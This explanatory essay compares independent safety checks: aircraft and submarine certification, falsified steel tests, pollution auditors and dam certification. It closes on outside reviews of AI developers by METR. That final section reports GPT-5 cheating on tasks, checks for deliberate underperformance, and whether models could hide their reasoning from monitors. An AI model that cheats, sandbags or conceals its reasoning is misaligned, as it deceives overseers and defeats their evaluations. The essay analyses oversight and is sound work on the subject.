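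Before the accidents, an audit by the inspector general found that the FAA's own audits often turned up minor problems, such as paperwork errors, rather than faults that could endanger an aircraft. It also found that FAA inspectors lacked the guidance and data to concentrate on the greatest risks, so the minor findings may not mean that Boeing's engineering was excellent.

In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions representing FAA staff objected to the agency's plan to do less checking during certification and more auditing afterwards. The unions argued that late audits were unlikely to find unsafe features, and that passengers would already be flying on the aircraft by then. Unions have an interest in arguing for more staff, but they were right about the timing, because an audit of MCAS in 2018 would have come after the MAX was in service.

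The findings on pressure are more mixed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review heard of signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA on the MAX. The FAA's interviews with members of the unit had led to a formal finding about pressure. The inspector general also found evidence of pressure at the time of the MAX's certification, but Insurance Journal reports that none of those issues related directly to work on the MAX.

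The evidence that pressure affected the approval of MCAS in particular is fairly weak. The evidence of fragmented review is much stronger, and is enough to explain how the design was approved. Boeing employees with complete job security would still have been looking at an outdated assessment. Pressure probably has more effect on whether employees who have doubts tell anyone. At Boeing, members of the unit had to try to resolve a difficulty internally before involving the FAA's experts. They could contact the FAA directly about technical points, but then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

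Two leading Republicans on the House committee drew a milder conclusion from the inspector general's timeline. In *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (Air Freight News, 2020), they say that the FAA followed the certification process in place at the time, and that its decisions depended on assumptions that it and Boeing must now re-examine. The technical reviewers found broadly the same about the rules on modified aircraft. But this does little to defend the process if an aircraft could pass through it with MCAS as it was.

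### Other countries' approvals

An airline needs its own country's authority to accept an aircraft, but foreign authorities do not usually repeat all the work of the authority that certified it first. This avoids a great deal of duplicated work, and many countries would do a full certification badly if every country had to do its own.

The European and Canadian authorities carried out some of their own reviews of how Boeing had developed the MAX. The European authority sensibly recommended that Boeing hand over its analysis of single and combined failures, which Boeing treated as an internal document. But the analysis left out the low-speed version of MCAS and did not work through the effects of one false sensor reading, so it might merely have reassured a reader who did not know about either gap.

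A foreign authority that accepts the FAA's approval also accepts the manufacturer's assumptions about who will fly the aircraft. The FAA requires co-pilots at American airlines to have 1,500 hours of experience, but many other countries have no such rule. Boeing also assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the previous 737. Air Canada and other airlines bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian Airlines flight had gone straight to the MAX. More experience might not have saved either flight, given how slowly professional pilots responded in NASA's study. But an authority in a country whose pilots differed from those Boeing had in mind had good reason to question the assumed four-second response time, even if it trusted the rest of the FAA's work.

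After the accidents, foreign authorities examined the evidence more directly. Nine joined the Joint Authorities Technical Review, where they spent two weeks with FAA and NASA colleagues reviewing certification documents held by Boeing, and questioned Boeing and FAA staff. American export controls limited what they could see, and the FAA said the review would not inform its decision on letting the MAX fly again. FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the agency set up a separate board of independent experts for the redesigned MCAS. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* describes the review's findings as a blow to the FAA's long-standing primacy among the world's regulators.

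### Reform

Congress responded in 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which gave the FAA extra enforcement powers. DeFazio and Larsen, the two Democrats who led the House investigation, welcomed these powers in a letter to the inspector general about a different fault on the MAX. An alert that should have told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on some aircraft. Boeing knew this for more than a year but told its customers only after the Lion Air crash. The FAA took no action against the members of Boeing's unit because they had followed their approved process.

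Penalties give a manufacturer a reason to disclose a problem it knows about, as with the alert. They do less when its engineers sincerely believe a change is unimportant, as Boeing's seem to have believed about extending MCAS to low speeds. Someone outside the company then has to learn about the change and assess it independently.

In February 2021 the inspector general published a full audit of the MAX's certification. The auditors found that the FAA had still not adopted a way to focus its oversight of Boeing's unit on the greatest risks. According to HSToday, they also found that the unit's process and structure did not ensure that its members were "adequately independent". The technical reviewers had already suggested one inexpensive improvement, letting those members speak directly and openly with the FAA's engineers without fear of punishment.

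## Submarine certification after the loss of USS Thresher

The US Navy deliberately divides the approval of its submarines among separate groups. Under a programme called SUBSAFE, three groups must all agree before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea. By contrast, Boeing's own employees approved much of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. SUBSAFE has a very good record, but it is harder to interpret than it looks because an employee of one supplier falsified test results for hull steel for 32 years, and the Navy accepted them.

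### The loss of Thresher

USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, then responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements, gave Congress the Navy's best explanation in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003).

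A pipe joint probably failed and let seawater into the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding. Spray short-circuited electrical components, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. To surface, a submarine blows compressed air into its ballast tanks to push the water out. On Thresher, moisture in the air system apparently froze and blocked the pipes, so the tanks emptied too slowly to offset the flooding.

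Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. During her last period in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found that 14% were substandard. If the others were similar, more than 400 joints were substandard in all. But the inspectors worked on a "not-to-delay vessel basis", which meant they could not hold up the submarine.

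### A narrow purpose and three authorities

The Navy created SUBSAFE within two months of the accident for the narrow purpose of keeping water out of the submarine and making sure that the crew can recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. For each class of submarine, a set of books shows which structures, systems and components SUBSAFE covers. This limited scope makes it easier to keep the requirements strict, because nobody has to weigh them against the submarine's other purposes.

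Naval Sea Systems Command, the part of the Navy that buys and maintains ships, divides responsibility among three groups. A programme manager runs the construction or overhaul and is responsible for cost and schedule. A technical authority, made up of engineers, controls the requirements, and the programme manager cannot relax them without its approval. The Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office, or SUBSAFE office, audits whether everyone has followed them. A programme manager who is running late therefore can't lower the standard alone or decide that the work meets it. A senior official makes the final decision and has to discuss any dissenting opinions first.

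The SUBSAFE office was only partly separate from the managers of the Navy's submarines. NASA (2002), in a comparison of its own practices with the Navy's, describes separate chains of command for the office and for the managers of new submarines. At the time, however, the same rear admiral was in charge of both the new submarines and the directorate that contained the SUBSAFE office. The managers of submarines already in service also worked in that directorate.

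NASA's team nevertheless considered the office strong and independent. They also thought it fairly safe from budget pressure, since the Navy can't use a submarine without certification. But their judgement rests mostly on what Navy staff told and showed them. The Navy also reviewed the report before publication and supplied some of the wording.

### Objective quality evidence

SUBSAFE certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning statements of fact about a product "based on verifiable observations, measurements, or tests". Examples include weld records, pressure test results, and forms on which workers have signed for jobs. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify work that lacks such records, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

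This rule protects against sincere overconfidence, which did so much damage in the approval of the 737 MAX. It also lets someone who was not present check the work years later, because the Navy keeps the evidence for the life of the submarine. Its weakness is that the checker usually receives the evidence as a document, and a record of a measurement adds little protection unless someone outside the organisation that wrote it sometimes verifies it.

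### One valve from supplier to sea

The table shows how much of the work of checking a valve that holds back seawater involves the valve itself and how much involves its paperwork. It combines NASA's accounts of the private shipbuilder Electric Boat and the government's Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, so a given valve may not follow this exact route.

| Stage | Who checks | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
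| Manufacture | The shipbuilder's supplier auditors, and government inspectors at selected suppliers | The supplier's methods and some of its products |
| Delivery | Inspectors at the receiving yard | The material, using tests that do not damage it |
| Installation | The yard's inspectors, and a Navy office based at the yard | The work in progress and the signed records |
| Before sea trials | The Navy office at the yard, then the SUBSAFE office | The records, and a sample of installed equipment |
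| Certification | The programme manager, the technical authority and the SUBSAFE office | The complete package of evidence |
| In service | Shipyards, maintenance units and the crew | The valve again, at set intervals |

Once the valve has passed its first inspection before testing, nobody may work on it without authorisation. Everyone who authorises, carries out or certifies later work must sign for it, and an independent person reviews the records. A repair can invalidate an earlier check, so these controls matter about as much as the original inspection.

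Before sea trials, the SUBSAFE office also picks a few critical components for what it calls a vertical audit. For a valve, the auditors ask who installed it, who inspected the work, and where those people's training records are. They also trace where the metal came from and ask for the results of its toughness tests. After an overhaul, they do this for at least three components.

Three components is a small sample. If 14% of components were faulty, the same share as the joints on Thresher, the chance that three chosen at random include a faulty one would be about 36% (1 − 0.86³). The auditors also spot-check a broader sample, and a vertical audit can expose a careless process even when the component is sound. NASA's team thought the audits also made people work more carefully, the opposite of Sagan's social shirking.

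At the end, the programme manager presents the evidence to the certifying official, with representatives of the technical authority and the SUBSAFE office present. If everyone agrees, the submarine goes on sea trials, often with some of its designers and senior managers aboard. A second review follows before the Navy lets the submarine operate without restrictions.

### Forty years without losing a certified submarine

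The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. From then until Sullivan testified in October 2003, it lost only USS Scorpion, in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. At the old rate, it would have lost about 13 in those 40 years. If losses were independent and the rate had not changed, the chance of losing no more than one would be about 1 in 40,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the decline, but several other explanations remain possible.

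Submarine loss rates before and after SUBSAFE are hard to compare, partly because submarines changed. The United States had no nuclear submarines at sea until 1955, so the earlier rate mostly describes very different vessels, although the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* attributes those losses to "the nuclear Navy" and calls SUBSAFE "wildly successful". Thresher was the only American nuclear submarine lost before SUBSAFE existed. One accident is not enough to estimate a rate, especially when that accident determined where the comparison starts.

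The Navy also made many changes at the same time. It immediately limited how deep its submarines could dive, and a board reviewed Thresher's design. A court of inquiry made 19 recommendations, which the Navy worked into its design and operating rules. Staff now attend annual training, where they listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Shipyards have 24 hours to warn each other about a problem that could affect another yard, and workers who report honest mistakes are not punished for them. Better designs and franker reporting could have prevented losses even if one person had signed every certificate.

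Nobody kept a group of similar submarines out of the programme for comparison. Scorpion comes closest to such a comparison, but Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. If he was right, Scorpion's loss is neither evidence against SUBSAFE nor evidence of what happens without it.

The Navy's history is another reason not to give the three-way sign-off too much credit. Audits began in 1963, but the Navy did not set up the present SUBSAFE office as an independent organisation until September 1985, to help tighten compliance. The office's audits found discrepancies, and a senior review group then found an "unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy lost no certified submarines in those lax years either, so the number of losses is a poor guide to how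 well the checks are working at any given time.

The review itself is better evidence, because a ceremonial check would probably not have reached such an embarrassing conclusion. The findings also continued on a smaller scale. When NASA's team visited, Portsmouth Naval Shipyard was holding about 140 formal inquiries a year into quality problems outside the reactor.

The Navy's reactor programme, Naval Reactors, complicates the case for strict separation. It sets the requirements for its reactors, manages the work and verifies compliance. According to NASA, it prefers to make safety part of everybody's job rather than the job of a separate group. By 2002 its ships had travelled 126 million miles without a reactor accident. *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman* credits the programme's culture of safety with 55 years of success. Bowman directed the programme, so he was not a neutral judge,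 and Naval Reactors does have its own inspectors at the shipyards. Still, two parts of the same Navy have excellent records with different arrangements, which suggests that the division of authority may matter less than having competent people with the power to stop the work.

### False test results for submarine steel

A foundry in Tacoma, Washington, was the Navy's leading supplier of high-yield steel castings for submarines. The shipbuilders Electric Boat and Newport News Shipbuilding used the castings to make hulls. The Navy required tests of the steel's strength and toughness to ensure that it wouldn't fail in events such as a collision. Fox News, citing the plea agreement, reports that the foundry's director of metallurgy, Elaine Thomas, falsified the results for at least 240 productions of steel from 1985 to 2017. That was about half of the steel the foundry made for the Navy.

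Bradken, which had bought the foundry in 2008, admitted the falsification in 2020 and paid $10.9 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). Thomas pleaded guilty the following year. The judge sentenced her to 30 months in prison and called her offence "a crime of pride and ego", because she thought she knew better than the people who set the standards.

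It is less clear why the shipbuilders and the Navy missed the fraud for so long, but the checks described above suggest an explanation. Inspectors at the receiving yard use methods that leave the metal intact, whereas a toughness test breaks a sample of it. They could probably confirm that a casting was made of the right alloy, but to learn how easily it would crack, they would have needed the foundry's test results. An auditor who asked for those results would have found them complete and signed.

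Each of the three authorities could refuse to certify a submarine, but all three relied on the same falsified results, which looked exactly like objective quality evidence and so gave them no reason to refuse. One foundry supplied both shipbuilders, so this was a common-cause failure like the one at Irregular. Thomas had been falsifying results for 18 years when Sullivan told Congress that the Navy had never lost a certified submarine.

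The gap in SUBSAFE that let false results through would also have let an honest error through. If the foundry's testing machine had given readings that were too high, everyone further along would have accepted those too. This weakens the defence that SUBSAFE's designers were thinking of mistakes and carelessness, and that almost any system of checks is vulnerable to a trusted expert who lies.

According to HeraldNet's *Feds*, the falsification came to light when a metallurgist being prepared to replace Thomas noticed suspicious results. In May 2017 a laboratory employee found that test cards had been altered, and there is no evidence that Bradken's management knew before then. The Associated Press (2020) reports that investigators later compared the company's internal records with the results Thomas had certified. At least some evidence of the fraud was therefore in the foundry's own files.

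Sampling would have worked very well here. If half of the certified results were false, five chosen at random would have had a 97% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.5⁵). An auditor would have had to compare each of the five with the original test card, or have another laboratory break a fresh sample of the steel. Retesting would have been better, since it would also catch a faulty machine and would not depend on the foundry's records. Sampling was far less promising in the Irregular case, where affected runs were very rare.

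Bradken at first told the Navy what it had found, but then made misleading statements suggesting that the discrepancies were not fraud. It later admitted that these statements had hindered the Navy's investigation. By 2022 the Navy had spent nearly $14 million, including 50,000 hours of engineering work, assessing the parts and the risk to 30 submarines, according to the Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022). The Navy is monitoring some of the castings in service.

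Bradken agreed to install a records system with fraud controls and create new positions to oversee laboratory testing. These changes are sensible, but they mostly improve the supplier's checks on itself and do not give the Navy its own measurement of the steel.

### NASA's safety staff and the loss of Columbia

NASA began studying the Navy's submarine programme in August 2002 and published its comparison that December. Navy programme managers could not waive a SUBSAFE requirement on their own authority, whereas NASA's had full authority over their engineering requirements and could adapt them to each project. NASA's programmes had historically waived many requirements they could not meet, though they tried to reduce the resulting risks in other ways.

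NASA's safety staff advised the programmes and gave them direct technical support, but were supposed to verify independently that the programmes complied. These jobs sometimes conflicted, because it is awkward to reject a solution that you helped to design. The Shuttle programme partly funded the safety office at the Johnson Space Center, which could create a conflict too. NASA also did not routinely conduct vertical audits before a Shuttle launch.

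The team suggested that NASA consider a safety compliance organisation with its own funding, outside the programmes' control. The team added that it did not mean to imply that NASA's existing processes were inadequate. In January 2003, 40 people from the Navy spent a week at the Kennedy Space Center learning how NASA prepared and launched the Shuttle. Columbia took off that week. A piece of insulating foam damaged its wing during the launch, which caused it to break up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

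The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia compared NASA with the Navy. In August 2003 it criticised the dependence of NASA's safety staff on the programme they were checking. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA's headquarters, to own the technical requirements and decide on all waivers. NASA accepted the recommendation and gave selected engineers formal authority over technical standards, much as the Navy does.

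Investigators who know that an accident happened can easily find an organisational flaw that seems to explain it. The 2002 comparison is valuable because it described the same weakness before Columbia was lost. It does not prove that an independent authority would have saved Columbia. Foam had struck Shuttles on earlier flights, and they had returned safely. An independent engineer with the power to stop a launch would still have needed to see more danger in those flights than the programme's managers did.

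The Navy also has advantages that NASA could not copy by reorganising. Submarine designs change gradually from one class to the next, and a crew often has more chances to recover from a failure. More than 100,000 people in the Navy have been to sea in submarines, while very few people at NASA have flown in space. A manager who approves a submarine may well be aboard for its sea trials.

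## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

NASA's Shuttle programme paid for part of the safety office that checked it, and Boeing employed the people who approved much of the 737 MAX. The effect of these arrangements is hard to judge because nobody knows what the same checkers would have reported if someone else had paid them. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat provides something close to that comparison.

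### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat that could cause heavy pollution have had to send the state regulator a yearly report by an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year to sample the plant's wastewater and the air from its chimneys. Normally the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

The system had safeguards. For example, an auditing firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for filing a false report. Even so, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the results unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. This suggests that many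 auditors were probably not taking all the required samples.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly chose 233 for the new system, and the other 240 continued as before. Each plant in the new system was randomly assigned an auditor. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges, which never competed to audit these plants, returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

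Towards the end, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants under the usual system, where the auditors had no warning that this might happen.

### The cluster just below the limit

The clearest evidence concerns dust from boiler chimneys, which may not exceed 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59%.

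Many auditors seem to have simply written down a number that was low enough to pass. Their readings clustered just below the limit, but the colleges did not find the same cluster. The colleges would have found it too if plants were spending just enough on filters to pass, or if the regulator had set the limit where most plants could barely meet it. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, and an auditor who was only trying to flatter clients would have had no reason to hide those.

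| | Usual system, auditors | Usual system, repeats | New system, auditors | New system, repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Assuming auditors reported no false violations, they missed about two-thirds of the violations under the usual system and about one in seven under the new one. Auditors under the new system still reported far more dust readings just below the limit than the colleges found, so some misreporting continued.

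Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters harder on the day of the audit, making an accurate reading look false when the plant was checked later. But plants under the new system could do this too, and their auditors still reported many more violations.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new system, so better auditors do not explain the difference either. Auditors in Gujarat could evidently report more accurately when they had reason to, although some psychologists had argued that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it impossible to be impartial.

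### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants under both systems. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and nearly all the reduction was in water pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the usual system, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings count for less.

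The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest plants had made most of the cuts, and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. The regulator's penalties probably explain why better checking changed behaviour mostly at these plants. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor.

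### What the experiment can and cannot separate

Each plant under the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from taking away the plant's choice of auditor and how much from the repeat measurements. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test every change separately.

Some of the changes would also make little sense alone. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could accept the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor whose work the colleges checked would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And an auditor who was assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees could not afford to take the samples.

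The bonus for accuracy began only in the second year. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the usual system, although the trend had been downwards. The researchers reasonably treat this as evidence that the bonus worked. However, they had also shown auditors how the pay formula would score their first-year reports, and learning that their reports were being scored may have had its own effect.

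The evidence that the repeat measurements mattered is weaker. Auditors reported more accurately at plants under the usual system if the colleges had recently rechecked one of their other clients. The researchers can also rule out extra money as the sole reason auditors became more honest, since a firm working under both systems had that money in either case.

The experiment shows that removing the client's control and checking the auditors together made a big difference over two years. That isn't enough to conclude that auditors lie simply because their clients pay them. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and, more tentatively, the benefits at $7,300. They warn that the effect might fade if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. According to 3ie, which helped fund the research, the regulator responded by changing its rules to make audits independent.

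### Bond ratings after 1974

When a company borrows by issuing bonds, rating agencies grade how likely it is to repay. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, while Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it was the only one of the two charging issuers. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general improvement in the economy is unlikely to explain the rise.

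S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. Jiang and colleagues calculate that this saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If S&P had just become more optimistic, it would probably have raised its ratings for other bonds too.

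Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict before. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers because mortgage securities with better ratings defaulted less often, even in the 2008–2009 financial crisis. But this only supports the order of the ratings, since securities with better ratings would still default less often if an agency rated every security one step too high.

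Making investors pay does not guarantee accuracy either. In an unpublished draft, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, which charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations make some investors hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so these investors, like issuers, may want inflated ratings. Changing who pays for a check improves it only if the new payer wants an accurate result.

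### Factory inspections

Clothing brands and other large buyers often have their suppliers inspected for child labour, unpaid wages and dangerous workplaces. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined 16,795 inspections of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Inspectors reported fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did.

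Short and colleagues compared inspections of the same factory, and buyers nearly always decided who would pay, so better factories being more willing to pay is unlikely to explain the findings. Interviews suggested that buyers did not base this decision on how many violations a factory had. But unlike the researchers in Gujarat, Short and colleagues had no repeat inspections to show which reports were right.

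Inspectors also reported fewer violations when somebody on the team had visited the factory before. They may have become friendly with the managers, or may have kept looking at the problems they already knew about. In the second case, a returning inspector would be a poor check on their own earlier work even if no money were involved. Gujarat's three-year limit addresses this, but Duflo and colleagues point out that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so changing auditors every year could do more harm than good.

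In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, inspectors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions. Checking whether a door is locked takes little skill, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the certification, although a factory that knows when inspectors are coming can unlock its exits for the day.

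### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil, releasing at least 12 million cubic metres of mining waste. It killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn children. Four months before the collapse, the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, had declared the dam stable.

According to Último Segundo's *Justiça alemã decide se TÜV Süd responderá por tragédia em Brumadinho* (2026), a mine must submit a declaration like this one to the Brazilian regulator twice a year or stop using the dam. People suing TÜV SÜD argue that refusing to issue it would have led to evacuations, restrictions and warnings. A checker's power to stop the work is usually a strength, but it also makes an honest refusal more damaging to the client, which gives a client who can drop the checker a strong motive to apply pressure.

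Prosecutors in the state of Minas Gerais allege that the subsidiary's report was false, and that emails from May 2018 suggest staff knew the dam was unstable and gave in to pressure from Vale. According to Estado de Minas' *Brumadinho* (2026), the lawsuit cites internal documents in which employees warned that TÜV SÜD could lose contracts with Vale if it refused to certify the dam.

TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility. It says that the dam was stable when its subsidiary issued the declarations, that the declarations complied with Brazilian law and technical standards, and that nobody has conclusively shown that the certification caused the collapse. It also says that it took no part in issuing the declarations. Vale declined to comment in May 2026, according to TNOnline's *Tribunal de Munique realiza audiências em processo contra TÜV SÜD*.

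A dam can be stable in September and collapse in January. But a mine relies on each stability declaration for about six months, so an auditor should also ask whether the dam will stay stable for that long. TÜV SÜD also points out that the authorities inspected the dam in November 2018 and found no safety problems. That inspection is stronger evidence if the inspectors calculated the dam's stability themselves than if they looked it over and assumed the declaration was right.

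Much of the technical dispute concerns the dam's safety factor, which is its strength divided by the forces that could make it give way. A dam with a factor of 1 is on the point of failing. According to Folhapress's *Ação civil na Alemanha contra empresa ligada a Brumadinho tem novas audiências* (2026), TÜV SÜD's certification rested on a factor of 1.09. An engineer who overestimated the dam's strength by 9% would therefore have certified a dam on the point of failing. That mistake could be honest, and having someone else pay the engineer would not have prevented it. A second engineer, whom Vale had not chosen, might have caught it by retesting the material and repeating the calculation.

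Prosecutors also say that other certifiers had already pointed out risks at the dam. That alone does not show that Vale went looking for a more agreeable one, but a system that allows clients to do so reverses the usual benefit of extra checks. When every checker must approve, as in the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, adding a checker makes it harder for something unsafe to get through. When a client needs only one approval and can ask several auditors, adding auditors makes it easier. If each auditor would wrongly approve an unsafe dam 10% of the time, independently of the others, a mine that can ask five of them will get its approval

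1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

or 41% of the time. Making auditors report every refusal to the regulator would remove much of this advantage.

The courts have been slow to settle what happened. In Munich, 1,456 survivors and relatives of victims, together with two municipalities, are suing TÜV SÜD for more than €600 million in a case begun in 2019. The court is applying Brazilian law, and heard an expert on it in May 2026. In December it began hearing three TÜV SÜD engineers, two Brazilians and a German. It also plans to have a technical expert assess whether a safety factor of 1.09 was enough. Último Segundo does not expect a decision before 2027.

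A separate German criminal inquiry may run out of time. Folhapress, citing German media, reports that prosecutors had brought no charges seven years after receiving the complaint, and that the court has ten years to try the case. The prosecutors blame the size of the case and the difficulty of getting and translating Brazilian documents.

### Reputation as a safeguard

The usual defence of letting firms hire their own auditors is that auditors have a reputation to protect. A certificate is worth buying only if other people believe it, so an auditor that approves everything should eventually lose its clients.

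Reputation may give some auditors a reason to do good work, even in Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, found that some auditors there did good work although the general standard was low. These auditors appeared to earn more, though the estimates are imprecise, and their clients incurred fewer costly penalties. The researchers suggest that an auditor's good reputation protected selected clients from the regulator's scrutiny. Cleaner plants may also prefer better auditors. But if a good reputation does make the regulator less suspicious, an auditor can earn one honestly and later use it to shield a dirty plant.

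Reputation also keeps auditors honest only when it is a reputation among people who want accurate reports. A plant that wants an easy report will look for an auditor known for leniency, and Gujarat had dozens of auditing firms competing on price. A market with a few large firms should do better, because each has more to lose. This may be why S&P's ratings rose by only a fifth of a category, but they still rose even though the agency's business depended on investors' trust.

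The argument from reputation is weakest where mistakes seldom come to light. Before the experiment, hardly anybody in Gujarat remeasured a plant's pollution to check the auditor's report. Dams rarely collapse, and almost eight years after Brumadinho no judgment has settled whether TÜV SÜD was at fault. An auditor tempted to sign weighs a contract today against a scandal that may never come. Repeat measurements changed this in Gujarat by exposing a false report within weeks, so reputation seems to work better as a supplement to independent checks than as a substitute for them.

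A firm may still choose its auditor even when it doesn't pay for the audit. The AI evaluator METR, for instance, refuses payment from developers but still needs their permission to test unreleased models.

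## Outside reviews that rest on what the AI developer supplies

METR refuses fees, so it avoids the conflict of interest that Gujarat's pollution auditors had, but it depends on developers for nearly everything it examines. Until the autumn of 2026, a developer that wanted an outside review usually chose the evaluator, set the timetable, decided what the evaluator could see, and supplied much of the evidence.

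METR's published reviews are a good record of how outside reviewers work with what developers supply, because METR usually describes what it received and on what terms. Most of them concern risk reports, in which a developer presents arguments and evidence about the dangers its models pose. METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 was the closest to an ordinary test. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also found many instances of cheating. Even in this evaluation, METR used OpenAI's answers to a list of questions to judge whether its own measurements could be misleading.

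| Subject of the review | What METR measured | What the developer supplied | What METR largely had to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model's abilities and behaviour | Access to the model and its reasoning | Answers about the model |
| Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Nothing new, though it had tested the models before | The full report, an internal review, sample data and answers to questions | Most of the answers |
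| Anthropic's section on automated research, May 2026 | Nothing new, though it had tested the model before | Survey questions and summaries of follow-up conversations | The summaries |
| AI agents inside four companies, May 2026 | The companies' most capable internal models | The models, and confidential information about their use and monitoring | Much of that information |
| The attack on Hugging Face, August 2026 | The agents' behaviour during one week | Records, and a few days in OpenAI's offices | That the records were complete |
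| Anthropic's section on misalignment, October 2026 | Nothing | The internal risk report | The evidence in it |

### An answer that changed when METR asked for details

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. It argued in part that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. This argument depends on how Anthropic trained the model. If training penalised Claude for writing down bad intentions, it might have learned to leave them out, and innocent-looking reasoning would be much weaker evidence.

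METR sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions it wanted to rely on, several of them about this reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the training pressure on the reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The exchange appears in an appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), though it is probably the document's best argument for outside reviewers. The mistake seems to have been honest, so Anthropic's own staff could have gone on repeating it.

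METR also tried to check the answers by asking to interview employees who had not seen what their employer had written and so were not primed by it. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact other employees privately, but METR had managed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account broadly matched the checklist, which is mildly reassuring. However, if one in ten of the relevant employees knew about an error, METR would have had only a 10% chance of hearing about it from one interview, and would have needed 22 interviews for a 90% chance.

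Anthropic also based part of its argument on how similar its new models were to earlier ones. It gave METR estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into training the new models, but METR could not verify these estimates directly. When it published the review, METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith on many points and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game them.

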